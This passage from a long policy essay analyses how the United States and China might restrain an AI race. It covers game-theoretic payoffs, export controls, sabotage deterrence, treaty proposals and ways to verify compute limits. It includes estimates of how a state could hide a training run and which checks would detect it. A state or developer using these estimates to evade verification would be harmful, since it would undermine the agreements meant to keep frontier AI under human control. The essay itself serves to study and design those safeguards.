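All these models have either two players or a handful of identical ones. The real race includes at least six large American companies and several Chinese ones, and restraint may require all of them to hold back. If each of ten companies is independently 95% likely to keep a promise, the chance that all ten keep it is about 60%. Governments can reduce the number of players by imposing one rule on all their companies, but then they have to enforce it.

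Abraham and colleagues list other gaps in their model. Countries may differ in what they would gain from winning, or read the same evidence differently. The second country to develop AGI might do better than the first by learning from its mistakes, and a few small accidents could turn the public against AI and slow a hasty country down. Both of these possibilities would make racing less attractive than the formulas suggest. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues more broadly that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars use them to explain.

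The payoffs are the weakest part. Nobody has measured how bad it would be for China to be beaten by an American superintelligence, and this section assumes that catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good because that makes the arithmetic easy. A commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* suggested that victory could be as good as doom would be bad, if it brought control over the whole future. An aging ruler might also hope that superintelligence would let him live more or less forever. If W is 90 instead of 10, the threshold rises from 10% to 50%, and a leader who put the risk at 20% would again face a prisoner's dilemma.

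## Rewards and threats that could change the calculation

Governments can do little about how badly a foreign leader wants to win, but they can change what that leader gets by racing or holding back. In the game, when the risk is 5% or 8%, a state that breaks a mutual promise gains 5, half the value of winning safely. A reward worth more than 5 for holding back, or a penalty of the same size for racing, would make it better off keeping the promise. Either one works only if it depends on what the state does, because a state that would keep the reward even if it raced, or suffer the penalty even if it held back, has no new reason to hold back.

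### Chips, models and money

The United States could reward China with advanced chips for keeping its laboratories within an agreed limit. Inspectors would check the laboratories every few months, and Washington would release the next batch of chips each time they confirmed compliance. It would stop deliveries if China broke the agreement.

Unfortunately, China would need the same chips to race. They keep working after an agreement ends, so a Chinese government could comply for two years, collect the chips and leave with a better chance of winning than it had at the start. Rented computing power is a safer reward. The owner of a data center can immediately cut off a company that trains its models there, and can see roughly how much computing the company does.

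Access to American models would help Chinese hospitals and universities, and American companies could withdraw it overnight. But Chinese developers could train their own models on the American models' answers, a technique called distillation, which American officials already accuse them of using. Sharing money would help a rival project least. Claire Dennis and colleagues, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), accordingly distinguish sharing the proceeds of AI from sharing the resources to build it or access to finished systems.

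A promise to share the proceeds of superintelligence would make losing the race less painful. If defeat counts as a loss of 20 and the risk is 20% or 30%, a state needs some assurance about its rival before it will hold back. If sharing reduced that loss to 10, the state would get −26 by holding back against a racing rival and −27 by racing, so it would hold back even without the assurance. However, nobody could force the owner of a superintelligence to pay, and a government that fears conquest will hardly rely on the conqueror's generosity. The promise would be more believable if both countries started paying early, from the income of AI products already on sale.

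### Linking AI to trade

Trade concessions avoid the main problem with chips, because goods such as soybeans can't be used to train a model. The United States might lower its tariffs while China kept to a limit on AI, and restore them after a breach. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the results of the two presidents' earlier meetings, including a $30 billion framework for tariff reductions and a trade truce that lasts until 10 January 2027. The agreement that replaces the truce could include an AI clause.

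George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that a farm deal would help Trump at home after the midterms. Senators from farming states might therefore vote for a package they would otherwise ignore. But negotiators may sign the farm deal and postpone the rest. Tariff relief is probably worth much less to Xi than catching up in AI, so it could make up for a small sacrifice but not for staying behind permanently.

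A quarrel about tariffs could also end the limit on AI. The two governments could prevent this by making tariff relief depend on the AI limit but not the other way round. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argues for a similar separation in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). He wants the countries to compete without restraint in most of AI, while a framework for weaponized and runaway AI holds regardless of the rest of the relationship.

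### What the American chip controls restrict

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls make China less likely to win an AI race, so it has less to gain from racing. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, and the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027.

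Chinese companies had been getting around the controls by renting American chips in other countries. On 16 November, as Trump was leaving for Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop this. It took effect on the 19th, the day he met Xi. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that exporters now need a license to supply any data center worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, whereas developers train frontier models on tens of thousands. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a license.

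Exporters also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Washington fears that chips sent there will end up in China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt. China accused Washington of using national security as a pretext and promised to take any countermeasures it needed, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

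The timing made the rule look like a bargaining move. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before meeting Xi. It also reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent's department drafted it while he was promoting cooperation on AI. But there was a simpler motive, since the Commerce Department was being criticized for failing to stop chip smuggling. In its announcement, BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, said the rule was meant to prevent circumvention and named nothing China could do to have it lifted.

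### Controls as something to trade

Washington has traded some of its controls before. In October 2025 it suspended a rule that had extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of the Chinese companies already on it. In return, Beijing paused new restrictions on rare earth exports, according to TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025). Phenomenal World (2025) reported that some China hawks saw an earlier easing of chip controls as a bid for concessions in trade talks.

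China had something to trade because it refines most of the minerals that chipmakers need. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned in February 2025 that each round of Chinese mineral restrictions would probably do more damage than the last and be harder to offset. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* concludes that Beijing's retaliation has turned export controls into a two-way contest. An American negotiator who threatens to tighten them must therefore expect a threat in return. So far the two governments have traded controls for controls, and neither is known to have offered to relax one in return for restraint in AI development.

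The most detailed case against trading away export controls is Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, believes that Beijing wants AI talks mainly to get technology. He expects China to reject or break any serious limit as long as it thinks it can catch up. Chinese companies are about eight months behind American ones, but China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. If Washington closed every loophole in its controls, the American lead could grow to 18 or 24 months. McGuire argues that China would then be frightened enough to welcome even modest limits on American AI, and would keep its own promises for fear of the Americans catching it cheating.

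Politicians and officials from both parties support the controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said after the November rule that the best American chips were "simply not for sale" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (Jenkins, 2026) argues that export controls exist to protect strategic advantages even when American companies lose business.

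McGuire explains why China would sign but not why the United States would. Suppose the controls raised the American chance of winning from 50% to 80%. At a risk of 20% or 30%, China would get −36.8 by racing against the Americans and −34 by holding back, so it would give up. The United States would get −24.2 by racing against China and −34 by holding back, so it would be keener to race than before. McGuire expects China to have little leverage in the resulting negotiations, which also means it could offer the Americans little in return for restraint. Such pressure might limit China but not the United States, the country most likely to build a superintelligence.

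The controls may also lose their power. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December by the American research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. In one, Trump lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers as part of a broader bargain. In the other, the administration and Congress tighten and enforce the controls.

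| American computing power as a multiple of China's | Controls traded | Controls enforced |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 | 12 |
| 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 5 | 17 |
| 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows quickly | 3 | 5 |

If Chinese factories do well, strict enforcement gives the Americans a fivefold advantage in 2030 instead of a threefold one. Washington would then get much more in exchange for its controls now than in three years. If the factories do badly, it would lose little by waiting. Critics of the controls add that they push China to build its own chips, which makes it more likely that the factories will do well.

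AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which the United States would sell China better chips as China's own improved, keeping the American lead constant. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than two million H200s. Washington could ration such sales as a reward, but it would do better to ration rented computing power, because it could cut off rentals in a day and cannot take back chips already sold. However, the December 2025 decision allowed H200 sales, and the November rule restricts rentals.

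Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also favor pressure, but they combine it with an offer. They expect China to refuse any deal that makes it permanently second, so they argue that the United States should be ready to throttle China's AI industry to get an agreement that slows both countries down. Unlike under McGuire's plan, Beijing would know from the start how to end the pressure.

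### Sanctions on countries that stay outside

If the two largest powers reached an agreement, a laboratory could still move to a country that had not joined. Members could respond by refusing to sell that country chips or cloud computing, and then by restricting its other exports. The ozone treaty of 1987 restricted trade with outsiders for a similar reason. Sanctions lower the payoff from racing and take away the profit from hosting someone else's project. However, members lose some trade, and smugglers will try to evade the sanctions.

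Sanctions have a poor record overall. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, who compiled the standard catalog of cases, counted roughly a third as at least partly successful. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reexamined 40 of their successes and accepted only five. Another political scientist, Daniel Drezner, argued in 1999 that governments are most willing to sanction their adversaries, but that adversaries concede least because they expect further disputes with the same opponent.

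AI sanctions would have a better chance of working against a small country than these figures suggest, because such a country could not replace American or Chinese chips. They would be much weaker against China, which has its own chip industry, or the United States, which has the companies that everyone else buys from. Sanctions could therefore help protect an agreement between Washington and Beijing once it existed, but would be unlikely to bring one about.

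### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known proposal based on a threat is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). MAIM is partly a prediction that governments will sabotage any rival project that threatens their survival.

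Suppose China learns that the United States is close to building superintelligence. China may be destroyed if the Americans lose control of it, and will be at their mercy if they don't. China cannot accept either outcome, so it tries to disable the project before it is finished. An American president who expects this has little reason to start the project. The argument also applies to leaders who dismiss the danger of runaway AI, since they can still fear a superintelligence that a rival controls.

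Under MAIM, a state has to respond before its rival's project is finished, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after an attack. If the response works, a racing state is less likely to win and a state that holds back has less to fear. Suppose each state has a 50% chance of stopping the other's project. At a risk of 20% or 30%, the loss from holding back against a racing rival then falls from 34 to 17, while the loss from racing is about 19. Holding back is therefore better even if the rival races, and remains so as long as the chance of stopping a project is above about 26%.

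These figures leave out war. The attempt spares the threatened state an average loss of 17, but a war might be as bad as losing control of AI, which is a loss of 90 in the game. The attempt would then be worth making only if the chance of such a war were below about 19%. The threat also does little to discourage a state that sees only a 5% danger. That state would still gain 2.5 on average by racing alone, because it would lose only money if its project were disabled.

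According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence of this kind requires red lines that states have communicated clearly and can monitor, and each state must believe that the other is able and willing to act. All of these conditions are hard to meet with AI. Monitoring is hard, for example, because satellites cannot photograph a better algorithm. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied to critics that a project on this scale needs huge data centers and many employees, so foreign intelligence services would probably learn of it.

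That seems right about whether a project exists. But a government that wants to act at the last moment also has to know how close the project is to success, and even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, found that hard to judge. A government that guesses wrong will either attack a harmless project or act too late.

The red lines are also vague. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives the example of training a model with some advanced level of hacking ability, which rivals could measure in different ways. Hendrycks and his coauthors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research by itself, and Hendrycks and Khoja defend this as a usable line. But AI now leads part of Anthropic's research, and Rhodium Group describes self-improvement as a spectrum with no single threshold, so the line is less clear than it may have looked in 2025. A government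 would have to decide whether to risk a war when AI led 60% of a rival's research or wait until it led 90%, using figures that the rival had no reason to report honestly.

The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that destroying data centers would go far beyond anything in current relations between the United States and China, and that most historical sabotage took place in wartime. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race rather than from their proposal. They argue that a state that fears for its survival will consider sabotage with or without a written doctrine, and that rivals who discuss their limits beforehand are less likely to go to war by accident.

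*Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly supports this reply. It finds that deterrence and racing both increase the risk of escalation, but that deterrence could buy time for safety research. It adds that such deterrence would probably be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving. Past attacks on nuclear reactors have had mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded with a larger, secret weapons program. Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 seems to have ended Syria's program.

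MAIM gives both governments a good reason to fear a race, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement. Before two rivals could rely on sabotage, they would need common red lines and a way to tell whether anyone had crossed them. With both in place, they would have done much of the work of reaching an agreement, and could use less dangerous penalties before resorting to sabotage.

### What middle powers could do

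Neither large power can make the most advanced chips alone. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and South Korean companies make most of the special memory they need. Japan supplies important chemicals and tools. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues propose that such countries ban superintelligence among themselves and put increasing economic pressure on countries that refuse to join, including the two large powers. This would make racing less rewarding for both powers at once, so neither could complain that the other had gained.

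Recent experience suggests that governments applying this pressure would quickly face retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, European carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. South Korea and Taiwan also depend on the United States for their defense. The United States claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, so it could hurt ASML and TSMC in return.

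Controlling access to a large market gives a government less leverage than it might seem. The European Union can require tests before a company sells a model to its 450 million people, but a developer could keep its most dangerous systems for internal research, as OpenAI did with the model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

Middle powers would have more influence if they withheld something Washington already wants. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China, largely at American request. The United States cannot match China's scale without a coalition, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. The allies could offer to keep enforcing their export controls if American companies accepted the same safety limits as Chinese ones. This would give the Americans a reason for restraint, which McGuire's plan lacks, without confronting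 them over everything at once.

Withholding supplies would still require the allies to act together, since each would gain by letting the others take the risk. Carney has called on middle powers to combine instead of competing for the favor of the great powers, and they could use Burnham's Manchester Compact as a common text for agreeing on what to withhold. Memory chips are one example, because Trump and Xi could not easily ignore an interruption in supply the way they would probably ignore a declaration.

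### When a threat makes the other side race

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1966 that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance. A man ordered to stop or be shot will keep running if he expects to be shot either way. Likewise, China's leaders need to believe that the pressure will end if they accept limits on AI, and that the United States will not use the pause to pull further ahead.

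American statements often give the impression that good behavior will not bring relief from export controls. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy whose other half is meant to "catapult" the United States towards AGI. A Chinese official who reads this has no reason to think otherwise. When Beall told a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

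Threats that take effect slowly are particularly risky. With the payoffs used here, at a risk of 20% or 30%, China does better to race against the Americans as long as its chance of winning is above one third. If it has a 40% chance today and expects tighter controls to reduce this to 20% next year, it has a reason to race now. Japan faced a similar choice after the United States cut off its oil in the summer of 1941 to stop its expansion in Asia. Its navy had fuel for perhaps two years, so waiting would have made it weaker, and in December it attacked Pearl Harbor.

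Controls are more likely to support an agreement if Beijing knows in advance the conditions for lifting them and if American laboratories accept the same limit. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes such a pact, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

The November rule could still become part of such a bargain. The Commerce Department has to decide on license applications from data centers that serve Chinese companies, many of them due by 17 February. Bessent could offer licenses for rented computing power to any Chinese developer that accepted a common limit and let inspectors check it, if American developers did the same. If China refused, the United States would have given up nothing and made the first specific test of Xi's willingness to accept a limit.

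## What an agreement would forbid and how each side could check the other

Before the United States and China could trade anything for restraint, they would have to define restraint in terms an inspector could check. Most draft agreements use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is a crude guide to how dangerous a model will be, but it requires expensive chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can detect more easily than ideas.

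### Four proposals

Drafts of this kind go back to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The strictest recent version, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and require official approval and monitoring above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could legally train its equivalent from scratch with the same methods, though people could keep using existing models. The treaty would also outlaw research towards more capable general-purpose AI but allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

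Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone trains a model that can do much of the work of AI research. Once such a model exists, an agreement would also have to control how people use it, which requires more intrusive checks. AI now leads part of Anthropic's research, so a treaty signed in 2027 might already need the controls that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid in their 2025 draft.

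*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a milder, conditional treaty. Developers working above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Nobody knows how to ensure that a model behaves as intended, so the treaty's effect would depend on how strict the institutes were. They could order a pause at once, or they might never order one.

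The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published its "Plan A" in July 2026, sharing it first with Axios (*First look*, 2026). The plan is a story, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, explains the terms. The two governments move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centers that each can audit. Companies keep training and selling models, but under a capability limit that rises at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s the limit stops rising at about the level of the best human minds, and AI systems of that level spend the following years working out how to make superintelligence safe.

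In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November limits on AI's abilities that could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it.

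| | What it limits | Threshold | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Ban above 10^24 operations, approval above 10^22 | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | After years of proven success in controlling AI, perhaps decades from now |
| Conditional treaty | Training that fails its audits | A compute threshold, with a pause if risks are unacceptable | Member states and their developers | No fixed end; a pause lasts while the risk does |
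| Plan A | Capability | A shared ceiling that rises over time | The United States and China, later everyone else | Around 2040, if AI has become trustworthy |
| OpenAI's limits | Capability relative to people | None yet | AI companies that agree | Each limit lifts once safeguards are adequate |

Both MIRI's treaty and Plan A would end the United States' lead. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of the MIRI treaty, and according to Astral Codex Ten, an enforced tie is one reason China might accept Plan A. An American president would have to think the danger was well above the threshold in the earlier game before giving up that lead.

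### Limiting compute or limiting ability

Officials can apply a limit on compute before training starts. A limit on ability may take effect one model too late, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. But a compute limit doesn't account for improvements in efficiency. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred perplexity as a measure.

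A model's perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a company could cheat on such a limit. It could build a highly capable model that never used the letter Z. The model's perplexity on ordinary English would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to words that do appear. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

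Perplexity also measures only the first stage of training. Larsen and colleagues think today's models may already be good enough after that stage for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. And companies would keep discovering methods they were not allowed to use, so a company that left the agreement could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit if an outside body enforced it, since governments and companies could improve a weak standard over time.

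### Counting the chips

To verify that a limit on compute is being kept, each side has to know that the other's declared data centers follow the rules and that it has no undeclared ones. Chip records are the best way to find undeclared data centers. Very few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors there could record each new chip and its buyer.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues propose finding them by combining sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, surprise inspections and intelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Outsiders find far less using public data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered more than 500 large systems but estimated that they made up only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Estimates of total sales, such as those in Epoch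 AI's *AI chips*, could at least show whether a country had declared far fewer chips than it bought.

A complete register would reveal where each country's armed forces and spies keep their computers. Both governments would probably ask for exemptions, and an exempt site would be an obvious place for a secret project. No such register exists. American export licenses cover some sales, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

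### Satellites and electricity

The largest AI data centers contain more than 100,000 chips and use as much electricity as a medium-sized city. Satellites can photograph the construction site, power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. Governments and private researchers already monitor data centers this way, and doing so reveals very little that the owner could have hidden.

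But a government could hide a smaller data center inside an existing factory. Large aluminum smelters use hundreds of megawatts, so a few dozen more would barely show. A shortage of electricity wouldn't stop a determined state either. Epoch AI, a research group, studied how large a national AI project could become and concluded that the supply of chips would limit it before the supply of power did. Satellites are therefore best at finding huge projects, and they can't show what a project is for.

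### What the chips are doing

The easiest way to cheat might be to use a declared data center and lie about the work done there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Brundage, 2025) describes six largely independent kinds of check: security features built into the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people.

A developer can make a training run checkable by saving copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data and settings. An inspector picks a stretch between two saved copies at random, repeats that part of the training on a trusted computer and sees whether the result matches. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023. It lets the inspector check whether the developer described the run honestly without repeating all of the training. It also exposes the developer's most valuable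 secrets, unless the trusted computer reports only whether the results match.

Inspectors also need to distinguish training from ordinary use. Thousands of chips training one model tend to work and pause together, so their power use rises and falls in a pattern that a meter can detect. But much of modern reinforcement learning consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks much like serving customers. A monitor that measured only electricity might miss this stage of training, which adds many of the newest abilities.

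Most of this equipment is not ready. Brundage concludes that governments could eventually verify the rules with confidence, but only after significant technical progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. Friedman is less hopeful in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, noting that the plan's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as late or not yet started. Friedman also objects to calling the plan "trustless", because each side would still have to trust the equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes.

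Auditors could start with company records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company would log every job run on its chips, including who ran it, on which model and for how long. An independent auditor would check the logs, and the company would publish how it divides its compute between customers, safety work and research into new capabilities. Dean and Larsen think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. For a company with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips, that is 60,000 chips, enough to train a frontier model.

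### Inspectors, insiders and spies

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access to data centers can often replace verification tools that do not exist yet. Inspectors can count chips, look for cables between buildings and compare a company's logs with its electricity meters, but they can also use their access to steal secrets. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear sites for years, but neither government is known to have admitted the other's inspectors to an AI data center. The nearest thing to such a visit is METR's review of Anthropic, which was published with heavy redactions.

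Whistleblowers could reveal a project that no instrument had detected. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to ban, so a secret laboratory would have to recruit from a small group whose members know one another. If the recruits stopped publishing, that might also reveal the project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb.

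Since January 2026, a California law has protected some AI employees who report catastrophic risks. It would not protect an engineer who told Chinese inspectors about a classified American project, and a Chinese engineer who talked to Americans would risk a trial for espionage. A treaty would have to make such reports legal and probably offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Even then, whistleblowing may become a weaker check over time, because if AI agents do more of the research, a secret project will employ fewer people who could report it.

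Rival countries already spy on each other and don't need permission to do so. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit insiders and follow shipments of chips. But an agency that finds a hidden data center may be unable to prove it exists without exposing its source. A treaty can reduce this problem by allowing each side a few inspections a year without having to give reasons. Inspectors can then find the evidence openly, without exposing the source.

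### A hidden training run

Suppose a government wants to train a model secretly with 10^26 operations in 100 days. An H100 chip can perform up to about 10^15 operations per second, and training typically achieves around 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. One chip therefore performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so the run needs about 29,000 chips. Each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so the whole run draws about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 33,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues give a price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, which puts the chips alone at about $900 million.

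| Size of run (operations) | H100s needed for 100 days | Power (megawatts) | Cost of chips | Check most likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 | $9 million | An insider |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 | $90 million | Chip records or an insider |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 | $900 million | Chip records |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 | $9 billion | Satellites |

The building for the 10^26 run would probably show up in satellite images but look like an ordinary data center. Monitoring devices would not help, because nobody would have installed them at an undeclared site. Chip records offer a better chance, since 29,000 chips would be missing from a list that inspectors had checked against factory output. However, this works only for chips whose sale somebody recorded. If the estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips is about right, China could have filled almost five such data centers in 2024 with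 those chips alone.

A research program also takes much more than a single training run. Developers try many ideas that fail, and these experiments can use more compute than training the final model. A secret laboratory trying to reach superintelligence would need far more chips, more staff and several years, which would give every check more chances to detect it.

MIRI's treaty would ban groups of more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. The limit is 16 because a group that size would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, and someone might notice it before then.

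### When less compute is enough

This arithmetic depends on a dangerous model needing a certain amount of compute, and that amount is falling. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations each, often far fewer. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, disclosed this as Kaplan (2026) was publishing Anthropic's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Biden's revoked executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26, and California's AI law uses the same figure, but a treaty with that threshold would not have covered most of the year's Claude models.

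A compute threshold could cover hundreds of inefficient models and still miss an efficient one that was more capable. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that about 10 models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24, the limit in MIRI's treaty, in a little over four years. In less than six years, 16 H100 chips could produce it within a year. If efficiency improved twice as fast, which METR's findings at Anthropic make conceivable, the compute needed would fall ninefold a year and reach the treaty's limit in about two years. Negotiators would have to cut any compute limit by at least two thirds every year to keep capability from rising,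 and the number of places to inspect would keep growing. Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Plan A would make better algorithms public, on the assumption that they could be used dangerously only in monitored data centers. backslashN suggests that this assumption may soon fail, or may have failed already.

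Vladimir Nesov, replying there, pointed out that Anthropic had spoken only of most of its models, so the strongest may have taken more compute. Nesov guessed that one recent Claude model needed about 25,000 H100s, close to the size of the hidden run worked out here. The compute that matters for an agreement is the amount needed for the most dangerous abilities, which may still be large. If a top model took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10^26. Another commenter concluded, more modestly, that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause cannot last as long.

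The AI Futures Project expects a secret laboratory to fall behind because it would have far less compute than everyone else. In its scenario, a hidden project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million by 2029. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate is plausible if AI progress depends on a vast number of experiments, but it is much too high if one good idea and a modest training run are enough, since 500,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in under six days. For this reason, MIRI worries about the absolute number of hidden chips, however small their share of the total.

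### Should an agreement restrict research?

MIRI proposes banning research that reduces the compute needed to train AI. Officials would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and allow medium-sized training runs only with approved methods. These measures could slow the open exchange of ideas on which the field has depended, but nobody could be sure that the exchange had stopped, because a new algorithm may start as a few lines on a whiteboard that a researcher can remember and take abroad.

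Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, relies on adding chips for most of its progress and tries to slow improvements in algorithms, but it requires developers to publish the ideas they do find. One critic in an online discussion called the publication requirement a fatal weakness, because somebody might publish a method efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic wanted criminal penalties for sharing advanced AI research, and wanted Chinese officials placed in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, answered that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

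Another participant pointed out that if officials from both countries watched each other's laboratories, as the critic proposed, both governments would learn of such a method and either could secretly use it. Each would then hold back only if it feared the machine more than it feared the other government, so the agreement would depend entirely on the argument from self-interest.

How urgently an agreement needs a research ban depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute. A participant in the same discussion estimated that about 90% of it depends on large scale. If that is right, limiting chips would also slow most algorithmic improvements, because researchers need big experiments to find them and big models to benefit from them. The remaining 10% would still add up over a long agreement. A research ban would be hard to justify for a pause of one or two years, but MIRI wants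 a halt that could last decades, and that probably couldn't survive without a research ban.

### Released weights and copied answers

Releasing a model's weights makes limits harder to enforce, because a secret project can start with a capable model and do only the further training, which may take a small fraction of the original compute. A rule against releasing the weights of more powerful models would at least keep secret projects from starting with better ones. Under Plan A, people everywhere could use new models, but the models would run in monitored data centers.

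Distillation, or training on another model's answers, spreads abilities even from models whose weights are secret. Providers can look for customers who ask suspiciously many questions, but a determined developer can divide the questions among thousands of accounts. The main protection for an agreement is that distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist. If the best models stay below a ceiling, it will help others approach that ceiling but won't easily take them past it.

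A copied model still needs chips to run. A small group of H100s may be enough to run one capable AI, but replacing a laboratory full of researchers would take thousands of copies working at once. Limits on hidden chips would therefore restrict what a secret project could do with stolen or downloaded weights.

### What imperfect checks can achieve

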